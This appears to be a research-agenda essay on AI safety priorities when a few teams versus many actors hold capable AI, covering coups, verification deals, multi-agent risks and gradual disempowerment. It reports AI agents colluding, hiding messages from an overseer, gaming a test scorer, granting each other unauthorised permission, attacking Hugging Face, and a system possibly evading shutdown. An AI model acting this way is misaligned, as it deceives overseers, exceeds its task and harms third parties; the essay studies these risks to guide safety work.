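*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, identifies three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The leader of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal only to that leader. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, including military ones, that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole use of capabilities such as weapons design and strategic planning. Successfully aligning AI doesn't remove any of these dangers, and an AI that reliably obeys its owner makes the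 first one worse.

Secret loyalties are a technical problem much like hidden misalignment, so the same blind test would work, in which one team plants a loyalty in a model and another tries to find it. Armed forces would need this test before buying AI from a company. Addressing the other two dangers would require rules about who may instruct the most capable systems, and records that no single person can alter. A company's board could adopt these rules, but a legislature would have to impose them on a government.

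The number of leading teams matters a great deal. If three companies have comparable systems, each can examine the others' models, and a government can buy from more than one. If one company leads, nobody outside it has an AI good enough to check what it is doing. The AI Futures Project seems to have taken this point seriously, since Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* proposes both slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. The case for more teams is in tension with the race model, in which more teams usually mean more risk. An agreement that removes the race would ease this tension, because extra teams could check one another without having to hurry.

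### Agreements among a few

Inspection is practical when there are few parties. If every party inspects every other, two parties need one arrangement, three parties need three, and fifty need 1,225.

*AI 2040* builds its deal around AI chips. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would supposedly need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

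That last estimate needs checking, because if the efficiency of AI training triples every year, the hidden 1.5% could do as much in four years as the country's entire stock can do today. Lasting a decade therefore depends on slowing such improvements, or on today's entire stock being well below a dangerous level. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that better chips and methods would eventually make the deal impossible to police, and gives this as one reason to finish within a decade or two. The history of arms control is another reason. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine and then expired. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

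Verification also changes how information affects a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't make agreements, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. If teams can make agreements, each needs to see what the others are doing before it will slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this possibility at the end of their paper. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* goes further, arguing for opening up the research itself so that people could learn which parts are frightening and stop doing them. Negotiators would want to know which facts reassure a rival without helping it catch up. A monitor that reports only whether a data centre is within the agreed limit would be a good start.

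A deal can limit one side more than the other. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no enforcement if both sides prefer it to racing. But when the prize for being first is large, it works only for some sizes of gap between the leader and the laggard.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about whether a few developers can coordinate. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models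 until it had better safeguards.

The companies lost time by pausing, which makes these pauses better evidence than statements of concern. But each company acted alone after trouble with its own systems, and neither is known to have made its pause depend on the other's. The August pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large run. The September pause is a harder test because it has no fixed end. If Anthropic and Google use it to pull ahead, OpenAI will have learned that pausing alone can put it behind its competitors.

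The September pledges come closer to coordination. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. The two rivals thus moved together on inspection, the easiest of the three steps, but agreed only in principle on the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

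On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It brought in more developers than earlier pledges, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment. Auditors could still be useful if they publish comparable findings, because a later agreement on pace would need auditors whom all the companies already allow inside. So far, there is much better evidence for coordination on inspection than on speed.

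### What the first safe system should do

A team that builds a capable system it can trust has to decide what to use it for before a less careful team catches up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 strategy worked backward from this point. It called for the minimal protective system that the Foresight Institute's participants discussed that year, because developers would then need to solve only the alignment problems that this system raises.

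Greenblatt and Larsen list more options for a leader whose AI has taken over safety research. If its alignment method requires few extra resources, the leader can give it away, and competitors will have good reason to use it. If the method requires many, competitors in a hurry will refuse it. The leader could then outpace them, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. The list also includes taking over the world, which research on coups tries to prevent. A company can't reasonably ask outsiders to trust its intentions while it keeps that option open.

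A useful study would take each proposed use of a leading team's system and estimate how capable the system must be, how long the task would take and what would happen if the system were slightly misaligned. For example, finding flaws in widely used software requires much less freedom to act than disabling a rival's data centres, and people can check the repairs. Company leaders and governments would need the study before the system exists, because a team with a one-month lead would otherwise spend most of that month arguing about how to use the system.

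## Research needs when many actors have capable AI

A government can inspect three AI companies but not every hospital, bank and shipping firm that runs its own AI, and criminal groups will refuse inspection. When many actors have capable AI, some will make mistakes with it and others will use it to commit crimes, however careful the leading laboratories are. Research therefore has to cover how thousands of AI systems affect one another and how to limit the damage when some safeguards fail.

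### An early list of questions

AI Impacts sorted the projects suggested at its January 2015 workshop into three groups: how a world with many influential AI systems might come about, what would happen in it, and how to make it safe.

One of the projects on how capable AI might become widely distributed would study ordinary software as a guide to AI. Researchers would measure how far ahead the leading team usually is and how often the lead changes. Epoch AI's index now shows both for AI itself.

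One of the projects on what would happen is a study of people who own capital but no longer do useful work. In a simple economic model, these people become very rich. But they would have to hold on to their property through what much faster minds would experience as ages, so participants suggested collecting data on past expropriations. Another project concerns democracy, since the rich could buy elections if they could quickly turn money into new thinking agents and each agent got a vote.

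One safety question is whether general safety methods carry over to a world with many AI systems. *Boxing* confines a system so that it can't affect the outside world, *stunting* deliberately limits its abilities, and *tripwires* shut it down at signs of dangerous behaviour. Each method can work on one system regardless of how many others exist, but it needs to be more reliable when there are more systems. If a laboratory's box has a 1% chance of failing each year, the laboratory has about a 90% chance of going a decade without an escape. If 1,000 owners use equally good boxes, about ten boxes fail every year. Better boxes would help, but researchers would also need to know how to find an escaped system and how much harm it could do before somebody stopped it.

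Participants also wanted a model of why people keep building insecure computer systems when they know how to build secure ones. That question is probably more urgent now than in 2015, because a good method of securing software helps only if the software's owners pay to use it.

### How one system becomes many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegation. There are four cases, because one or several people or institutions may delegate to one or several AI systems. In each case, people need to understand the systems, instruct them, and regain control when instructions fail.

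Most technical safety research has dealt with one person and one system, where the meaning of alignment is fairly clear. If five owners with conflicting wishes run twelve systems, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its owner, or that all twelve together produce a result the owners can accept. A method that achieves the first may not achieve the second.

Even a single system raises new problems when several people share it. Suppose a committee oversees an AI system, and one member suspects it is misaligned. She may hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest research on how a committee can deliberate in private, and on training a system to ignore private discussions it sees by accident.

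They expect the period when one owner controls one system to be short. Outsiders will want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rivals who see what the system can do have good reason to imitate it. A company could resist these incentives by keeping its system to itself. But the record of 2026 supports the prediction about imitation, since ten developers reached GPT-5's level within a year.

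Research on one-to-one delegation can help later research and still cause harm when companies use it. If a breakthrough made it easy to build an AI system that serves one customer well, companies would sell such systems to millions of customers before anyone had studied how the systems behave together. On May 6, 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms set off a sudden crash in the American stock market. More capable systems with a wider range of action could cause larger accidents that are just as hard to foresee.

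Critch and Krueger recommend studying the case of many owners and many AI systems before the world needs the results, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. They don't predict whether coordination would fail without this technical preparation. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments took 14 years to agree on after scientists discovered the damage. Coordinating on AI could be harder, because governments could find the factories that made those chemicals, but copying a published model doesn't require a factory. AI capabilities have also recently spread in far less than 14 years.

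### When obedient systems conflict

Suppose ten companies each have an AI agent that decides whether to run an expensive security test. Skipping the test saves a company $1 million but leads to extra break-ins that cost each of the ten companies $300,000. An agent that faithfully serves its owner skips the test, because the owner comes out $700,000 ahead whatever the other agents do. When all ten skip it, each company saves $1 million but loses $3 million to break-ins, for a net loss of $2 million. Aligning each agent more closely with its owner wouldn't change the result.

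*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) would class this as *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. The paper distinguishes conflict from *miscoordination*, in which agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate when they should compete.

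Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by training one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The opposite rules made failure likely from the start, and the models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many problems of this kind, except when agents have no time to communicate.

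The evidence on conflict includes GovSim, a test in which AI agents share a resource such as a fishing lake or a pasture. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In a separate study, AI agents controlled eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start. These results come from older models, and games are weak evidence about how a military would use AI. But greater ability may not reduce conflict, because an agent that gets better at pursuing its owner's interests may also get better at taking a shared resource before others do.

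The collusion example comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing software from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs learned to keep prices high. Programs can learn this without being told to collude, which makes it hard to say who broke the law.

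Collusion could also undermine safety methods that use one AI system to check another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and 26% of them reached another model without an equally capable overseer noticing. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 18%. A bank that uses one AI agent to approve payments and another to audit them would want to know how often the two can deceive it, and that rate may change with every new model.

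Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems in groups, because developers mostly test each one on its own. A useful test would include systems from rival companies and some that deliberately misbehave. It would also vary the number of agents, since a market that is stable with ten agents could become unstable with ten thousand.

### Patchwork AGI

Interaction between agents might also produce abilities that none of them has alone. Critch and Krueger described a simple case in 2020. One group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a crucial skill, and another group publishes an algorithm that provides that skill. The system finds the algorithm and becomes too powerful to stop, although neither group intended this.

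Tomašev and colleagues extend this idea to networks of agents with complementary skills. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that AGI might first arrive as such a network. To write a financial report, for example, one agent has a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them with code, then combines the results. With enough agents and skills, the network could do nearly any cognitive task.

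Their economic argument resembles Drexler's case for AI services. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so customers choose cheaper specialists, and developers can make money by sending each task to the right one. Common technical standards let agents find and hire one another. A better program for dividing up work could then make the network much more capable almost at once. The network could hire people for tasks it can't do, such as physical work, and still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals.

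A network of AI agents with many owners might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because it has no release date before which a company could test it, as it would a single system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that any group completes and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters with heavy traffic, which might be forming an "intelligence core".

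A fair comparison between a group of agents and a single member gives both the same total working time. If a hundred agents work for an hour each, the single agent should work for a hundred hours. Otherwise, any difference a monitor finds may only reflect the group's extra working time.

### How likely is a patchwork?

Part of the case for the hypothesis is now out of date. As evidence that individual agents fall short, Tomašev and colleagues write that most models can't complete software tasks longer than three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A single agent with a search engine and a way to run code can now do much of the work in the financial example, and as individual models become more capable, they need less help from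 other agents.

The economic argument has held up better, but it supports a different conclusion. Say a specialist charges $2 for a task and fails 10% of the time, while the best general model charges $10 and always succeeds. Trying the specialist first and using the general model only after a failure costs $3 on average. This explains why a network might do most of the world's routine work, but not why it would be the first to do tasks that the best single model can't, since the hard cases here go to that model.

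Passing work between agents also introduces errors. If ten agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, the job succeeds 60% of the time. If each agent is 99% reliable, it succeeds 90% of the time. Improving the agents therefore makes a network much more useful, but it also makes the best agent much more useful on its own.

Other researchers are more optimistic about groups of agents. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from mathematical models that systems of cooperating agents can learn more efficiently than a single large model, though they also discuss how unstable current systems are. *Holos* (2026) presents infrastructure for very large groups of agents and describes collective intelligence as arguably the more plausible path to AGI, a conclusion its designers have an interest in reaching. Neither a theorem about idealised learners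 nor a large working network would settle whether a group reaches general ability before its best member does.

The hypothesis seems most plausible if the agents are many copies of a few very capable models. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this and note that copies may work together unusually well. But one company might then own the whole patchwork, as OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That company could stop its agents by shutting down its computers. If the agents had a thousand owners, some of them running open-weight models at home, no one could stop them all this way.

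### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose making networks of agents safer by having the agents trade inside controlled markets protected by four layers of defence. The table summarises each layer and one of its weaknesses.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the rules under which agents deal with one another | Limited contact with the outside world, verified owners, automatic halts | Useful agents need contact with the outside world |
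| Safety of each agent | Sets minimum standards for joining | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown | Agents that are safe alone may do harm together |
| Monitoring | Looks for new dangers while the market runs | Maps of who deals with whom, simulated attacks, human overseers | Agents may act faster than people can follow |
| Regulation | Supplies outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Agents may move to a country with laxer rules |

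Some of these measures make agents or their owners pay for harm. Agents that share a database could pay a fee for adding information. An entry that repeats 95% of what is already there would cost a lot, because it slows down everyone else's searches. An agent might also have to deposit money before taking on a risky task and lose the deposit if it misbehaves. If misbehaviour would earn its owner $10,000 and the overseers catch half of all cases, the deposit has to exceed $20,000 to deter it. No owner could deposit enough to cover the damage from a pandemic, and somebody who wanted to cause one wouldn't care about losing the money.

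The four layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each one independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four miss one event in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same AI model to evaluate agents' behaviour, and that model misclassifies 5% of dangerous events as safe, at least one event in 20 gets through. Researchers should test the layers together and look for a single trick that defeats all of them.

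A larger difficulty is that somebody has to run the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs some central enforcement, which a powerful group or the patchwork AGI itself might capture. The plan also depends on agents joining. A company may accept identity checks and safety tests to win customers, but safer agents may lose business to cheaper ones unless customers will pay extra for certified safety. A gang that runs a stolen or open-weight model on its own machines has no reason to join.

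### Preparing for misuse

Actors outside any controlled market can still do harm, so their potential victims need to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She argues that keeping a capability rare forever would require ever more intrusive controls as the cost of building it falls, and that using the buffer to prepare would be better. An adaptation buffer is like W for a single capability, such as finding flaws in software.

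Given the lag that AISI measured for cyber capabilities, the electricity company that needs 400 days for its repairs would have to start them six to nine months before a new capability appeared anywhere. A public warning when the capability first appeared would come too late. Researchers could help by predicting which dangerous capabilities are about a year away, or by finding ways to shorten the repairs.

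*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) divides preparation into *avoiding* harmful uses, *defending* against those that occur, and *remedying* the damage. If criminals use AI to extort money from hospitals, police can make extortion less profitable, hospitals can repair their software, and backups can restore patients' records. The effects of these measures multiply, so none of them has to be very good on its own. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeeded, causing $5 million in damage each, the total would be $500 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per successful attack would reduce it to $62.5 million. Remedies offer little after a catastrophe that kills most people, so preparing for one depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

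Open-weight models need safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anybody who has the parameters can train it to stop refusing. Developers could instead remove dangerous material, such as methods for making viruses more infectious, from the training data. A user would then have to train the model on the missing material, which might be too expensive for a small gang but not for a state. Developers could measure that cost before release by paying a team to restore the missing ability. Removing data works less well for hacking, because a model that can find and repair software flaws can already do most of what an attacker needs.

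Critch and Krueger suggest hiding a model's code from the public and from most of the staff who work on it, so that few people can alter it. This is incompatible with open release. Hiding the code could still give more time to a company that sells access to a dangerous model. A staged release could also give more time, by letting defenders have the model some months before its parameters become public.

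The value of this time depends on whether older AI can protect people from newer AI. Researchers could test this by giving last year's best model three months to repair a copy of a hospital's network, and then having this year's best model attack it. If the attacker usually fails, a year of preparation with valuable AI is very useful. If it succeeds as easily as it would have before the repairs, a positive H offers much less protection than its length suggests. Repeating the test with two-year-old models, and with networks that people had repaired without AI, would show how quickly the protection wears off.

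### Slow loss of influence

People could lose control of their future without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to act on what people want. Each step could look sensible, because replacing managers with AI cuts a company's costs and helps a ministry answer letters faster.

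Critch and Krueger had described an economic version of this. In their scenario, companies that run without people gradually outcompete all the others, including those in mining and forestry, until they can supply one another with everything they need. People then have nothing to offer in trade. The companies could use up resources or pollute the environment until people can't survive, though nobody decided to create such an economy.

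Rising incomes could hide the change. Suppose the part of the economy that serves people starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, while the part that serves only machines starts at 10 and grows by 30%. After 20 years, the human part has grown to about 265, so people are much richer. But the machine part has reached about 1,900, and the human share of the total has fallen from 91% to 12%.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if they own the machines, because the various kinds of influence depend on one another. Shareholders can dismiss an AI manager, and voters can tax companies that employ nobody. But property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes may listen more to whoever controls the machines. Voters might prevent this with good laws, but they would have to pass them while they still have enough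 influence. The argument is strongest if people hand over economic and political work at about the same time. If governments keep human officials and soldiers long after companies have automated, people have a much better chance of regaining influence.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said after a workshop on this subject that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to human interests being respected after AGI (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). Duvenaud already takes the danger seriously, and the field is young, so the lack of proposals doesn't show that no such path exists.

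Useful research would begin with measurement. Economists could track how much income goes to people who have no control over AI, and political scientists could count the public decisions that officials approve without being able to explain them. Legal scholars could work out which decisions should stay with people even when AI would decide better. A longer H gives people more time to prepare for cyberattacks, but it can make this problem worse. Ten years of valuable AI before the first dangerous AGI would give hospitals time to repair their software, but it would also give companies and governments time to learn to do without people.

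### When many can build an unsafe AGI

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes the hardest case for all these measures, in which a very large number of people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal considers this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.

Suppose the first group could build an unsafe AGI in year 5, a thousand groups could by year 6, and the first safe design arrives in year 8. For two years, all thousand groups have to refrain from building an unsafe one. The table shows the chance that at least one group builds it anyway, assuming each group decides independently.

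| Groups able to build it | Yearly chance of 0.1% per group | Yearly chance of 0.01% per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |

Persuading groups to be careful helps, but if 999 out of a thousand refuse to build a dangerous system, the last can still go ahead. That group needn't be malicious, because, as Critch and Krueger point out, developers may fail to recognise how powerful or misaligned their system is. Deposits, insurance and lawsuits won't deter a group that believes its system is safe. Agreements like those among a few leading companies are also unworkable among a thousand groups, because 499,500 pairs would have to inspect each other. Controlled markets could help investigators notice an unusual purchase, but they can't restrain a group that doesn't use them.

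Restricting hardware still works if an AGI needs a lot of it. Critch and Krueger propose research on how much computing power and data a group would need to build a system that humanity couldn't stop, so that governments could require larger projects to register. They warn that many groups would then stay just below the limit, as drivers do with speed limits, and that publishing the figure might help malicious groups. The limit would also stop working as efficiency improves. If an unsafe AGI takes 27 times as much computing power as a group can get without registering, and efficiency triples every year, the limit holds for three years. That is just long enough in the example if the limit takes effect in year 5.

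Stronger defences, such as better-protected power grids and faster vaccine production, raise the danger threshold, so fewer groups can reach it and those that do reach it later. Groups that have held valuable AI for years could do much of this work in advance. But the defences would have to withstand the strongest of a thousand possible systems, including any that copy themselves and cooperate. Backups and emergency services are also little use against a system that has permanently taken control.

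The most direct remedy is to make a safe design available sooner. In the table's worst case, having it in year 7 instead of year 8 would reduce the chance of a failure from 86% to 63%. A careless group could still build the unsafe version. Therefore, either the safe design has to be about as cheap and capable as the unsafe one, so that few groups have a reason to build the unsafe one, or its owners have to be able to use it to protect everyone else.

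## The argument for separate agendas and the objections to it

A company that suspects its best model of hiding something and a hospital that wants to keep extortionists out of its network need different help from AI safety researchers. That alone doesn't show that the field needs two agendas, because a single agenda can contain both problems. The full argument has four premises:

1. The concentrated and distributed situations raise different research questions.
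2. Work suited to one situation is worth much less in the other.
3. The situations stay apart, so a world that starts in one doesn't soon turn into the other.
4. The choice of agenda doesn't affect which situation arises.

The argument needs premise 2 because otherwise one list of questions would serve both situations, and premise 3 because otherwise researchers who followed one agenda would soon need the other. Premise 4 lets researchers take the situation as given. If premise 4 is false, they also have to ask which situation would be better, because their own work may influence which one comes about.

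Even if all four premises are true, the argument supports separate questions better than separate budgets, since one institute could run both agendas.

### One system or many

The most serious challenge to premise 1 comes from the standard argument for fearing AI that seeks power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the leading version, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) condenses into four claims. They are that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have large effects, that this problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. None of these claims mentions how many systems there are or who owns them.

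*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) argues that people could permanently lose power either to one system that dominates the world or to many misaligned systems that compete and cooperate with one another. Carlsmith compares the second case to the position of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. He also argues that serious danger doesn't require one group to pull far ahead of the rest. On this view, the central research problem in both situations is how to build capable AI that doesn't seek power its users never meant it to have.

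This objection shows that the situations share one very important question, but Carlsmith's own account also contains questions that depend on the number of actors. Once somebody can build such systems, he expects a growing number of others to gain that ability unless someone actively prevents it. Some will be overconfident, and some will care more about profit than about the harm they might do. Researchers then have to study how to make the least careful developers more careful, which is a small part of the problem when there is only one developer.

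How much the number of developers matters depends on how hard alignment is. If each developer has a 99% chance of getting it right, the risk of failure is 1% with a single developer, and the risk that at least one fails is 39% with fifty independent developers. If each has only a 10% chance, the risks are 90% and nearly 100%. Adding developers makes the most difference when a careful team usually succeeds. If alignment is nearly hopeless, one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and research on the alignment problem itself deserves priority however many developers there are.

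Who else has AI also affects what happens after a system starts seeking power. Carlsmith stresses that the system's success depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its own abilities, and people may be able to use other AI systems to detect and resist it. How well weaker AI can restrain stronger AI is a pressing question when thousands of organisations have weaker systems, but if only one laboratory has useful AI, the question applies only to that laboratory's own older models.

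The objection also applies only to misaligned systems. Obedient AI controlled by a gang or a would-be dictator calls for quite different research. Premise 1 therefore still holds, though the two lists of questions share one near the top.

### How far one list of questions overlaps

To test premise 2, one would like to see a single group of researchers rate the same questions for different situations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done something close to this. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) contains about 400 research questions, organised by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same four:

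- In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.
- In *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide.
- In *Light-Touch*, private companies carry on with little interference.
- In *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

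MIRI favours the first and calls the other three reckless.

The National Project is closest to the concentrated situation, since its purpose is to keep powerful AI away from everyone else. Light-Touch, which MIRI expects to lead to the open release of highly capable models, is closest to the distributed one.

MIRI lists the 18 questions it most wants answered and marks the scenarios in which an answer to each would be "very helpful" or of medium help. The table counts these marks but leaves out a fifth category, for questions that help people understand the world in general.

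| Marks | Questions out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Some help in at least two scenarios | At least 17 |
| Very helpful in at least two scenarios | 7 |
| Very helpful in the National Project | 12 |
| Very helpful in Light-Touch | 3 |
| Very helpful in both of these | 2 |

Almost no question on the list is useful in only one scenario, as the top row shows, which is an argument for a shared agenda. But ten of the 12 questions that are very helpful in the National Project get a lower mark in Light-Touch, or none, which is an argument for separate agendas. Both arguments read the list correctly, and together they support ranking largely the same questions differently for each scenario.

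MIRI marks two questions as very helpful in both the National Project and Light-Touch scenarios. One is how AI projects and governments should respond to an AI emergency. The other is what plan would let a project either build aligned AI or notice in time that its approach was too dangerous. An overlap of two is what chance would produce, since scattering 12 marks for one scenario and 3 for the other at random over 18 questions would give both marks to 12 × 3/18 = 2 questions on average. On this list, then, a funder can't predict whether a question is very helpful in Light-Touch from whether it is very helpful in the National Project.

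The National Project and the Off Switch overlap much more, with five questions that are very helpful in both. This makes sense because both plans depend on controlling chips, secrets and a small number of developers, even though one involves racing ahead and the other stopping. The research seems to depend more on how many actors have to be controlled than on what the controllers want.

These counts probably deserve little weight, because MIRI chose the questions, rated them itself and spent less time on Light-Touch, which it considers unstable. The shortage of questions for a world of many private developers may reflect MIRI's interests. The list also covers governance, so it leaves out most technical alignment work, where more overlap is likely.

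### Cheaper alignment and shared results

Researchers call the extra cost of making a system aligned its *alignment tax*. Research on lowering this tax seems relevant to both agendas because it makes an aligned system cheaper no matter who builds it, but it doesn't help equally when a few teams lead AGI development and when capable AI is widely distributed.

Say that alignment adds 20% to the cost of a system. A leader two years ahead of everyone can pay that, and would align its system anyway. Now take 100 companies that compete on price, and let the highest extra cost they will accept range evenly from 0 to 25%. At 20%, only 20 of them align their systems. If research cuts the extra cost to 2%, 92 of them do. The same result that saved the leader some money has changed what 72 companies do. (The other eight may still be enough to cause a catastrophe, so cheaper alignment doesn't make defences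 unnecessary.)

Work on getting developers to agree to accept the alignment tax together is more valuable when only a few teams lead, because such an agreement would be much harder to arrange among 100 companies. So premise 2 is false for research that lowers the tax and mostly true for research on how a small group can share it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of researchers, identifies safety work that even rivals have reason to share. Such a list is useful to anyone trying to get American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate. But rivals will share a result if it doesn't help either of them beat the other, and such a result isn't necessarily useful both when a few teams lead and when capable AI is widely distributed. For example, two leading laboratories might share a method for inspecting each other's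 data centres that could still be useless against a thousand small groups that refuse inspection.

### Many agents inside one company

The behaviour of large groups of AI agents is relevant to leading AGI teams as well as to the distributed situation. In July 2026, a large group of agents that all belonged to OpenAI caused serious harm. Critch and Krueger's work on delegation and the research on multi-agent risks, however, both concern systems with many owners.

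OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and used it to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

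According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents divided up the work and took on goals from one another. One agent had doubts about acting outside its task but went ahead after another gave it permission, which neither had the authority to give. Others refused to take part. OpenAI believes the agents' secret communication grew out of training that taught them to work together openly. It now trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and calls this work "multi-agent alignment".

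A company years ahead of its competitors would also need research on groups of agents, perhaps more than anyone else, because it would run more copies of the most capable system. Testing one copy at a time can't show how an agent that hesitates behaves when another encourages it to proceed. Research on groups of agents therefore belongs on a shared agenda rather than on one specific to widely distributed AI.

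According to Greenblatt, most of the activity in the incident came from a single internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The agents had similar tasks and did not serve rival owners, so researchers can't learn from the incident how a bank's agent would bargain with a supplier's, or whether two companies' pricing agents would collude. Those questions still arise mainly when capable AI is widely distributed.

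Having one owner did make the agents easier to stop, but only once someone understood what they were doing. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20. A plan that relies on a single owner to switch everything off needs research on how warnings get passed on within a company.

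The evidence is limited because the investigators worked mainly with data from July 7 to 13 that OpenAI had provided, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. The test also ran without the protections that customers' agents have. In OpenAI's later measurements, its usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is good evidence that groups of agents can misbehave inside one company, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do so in ordinary use.

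### When one situation turns into the other

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. A single theft can end a team's monopoly on dangerous AGI, and Carlsmith expects the number of capable actors to grow even without theft. When the spread time W is short, a world with only a few AGI teams soon faces most of the problems that come with many dangerous systems. This suggests pursuing the agenda for a few teams first and then the one for many actors.

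But research takes time. If a programme takes L years, work on the first dangerous AGI must start by

T1(D) − L,

and work on a world where many actors hold dangerous AGI must start by

T1(D) + W − L.

The two start dates are exactly W apart. If L is three years and W is five, researchers can wait until two years after the first dangerous AGI appears before they start work on its spread. If W is six months, they have to start two and a half years before it appears. That is only half a year after the first programme starts, so the two programmes would overlap for nearly the whole period. Research on repairing software should start earlier still, because the first dangerous system could attack before it spreads.

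The change can also go the other way. MIRI doubts that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control once private companies' models affect national security. Suppose a government takes over the two leading laboratories and forbids them to sell their newest models. H stays positive, but one team controls the frontier. In this mixed case, people need both agendas at once.

A good reply in defense of premise 3 is that even a short phase can contain an irreversible event. If a small group uses the first dangerous AGI to seize power in month three, it doesn't matter that the system would have spread to fifty actors by month nine. Some research on the few-team case must therefore be finished and ready to use, whatever people expect to happen later. This reply justifies a distinct set of research questions, but it doesn't show that one group of researchers can ignore the other's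 work until a signal arrives.

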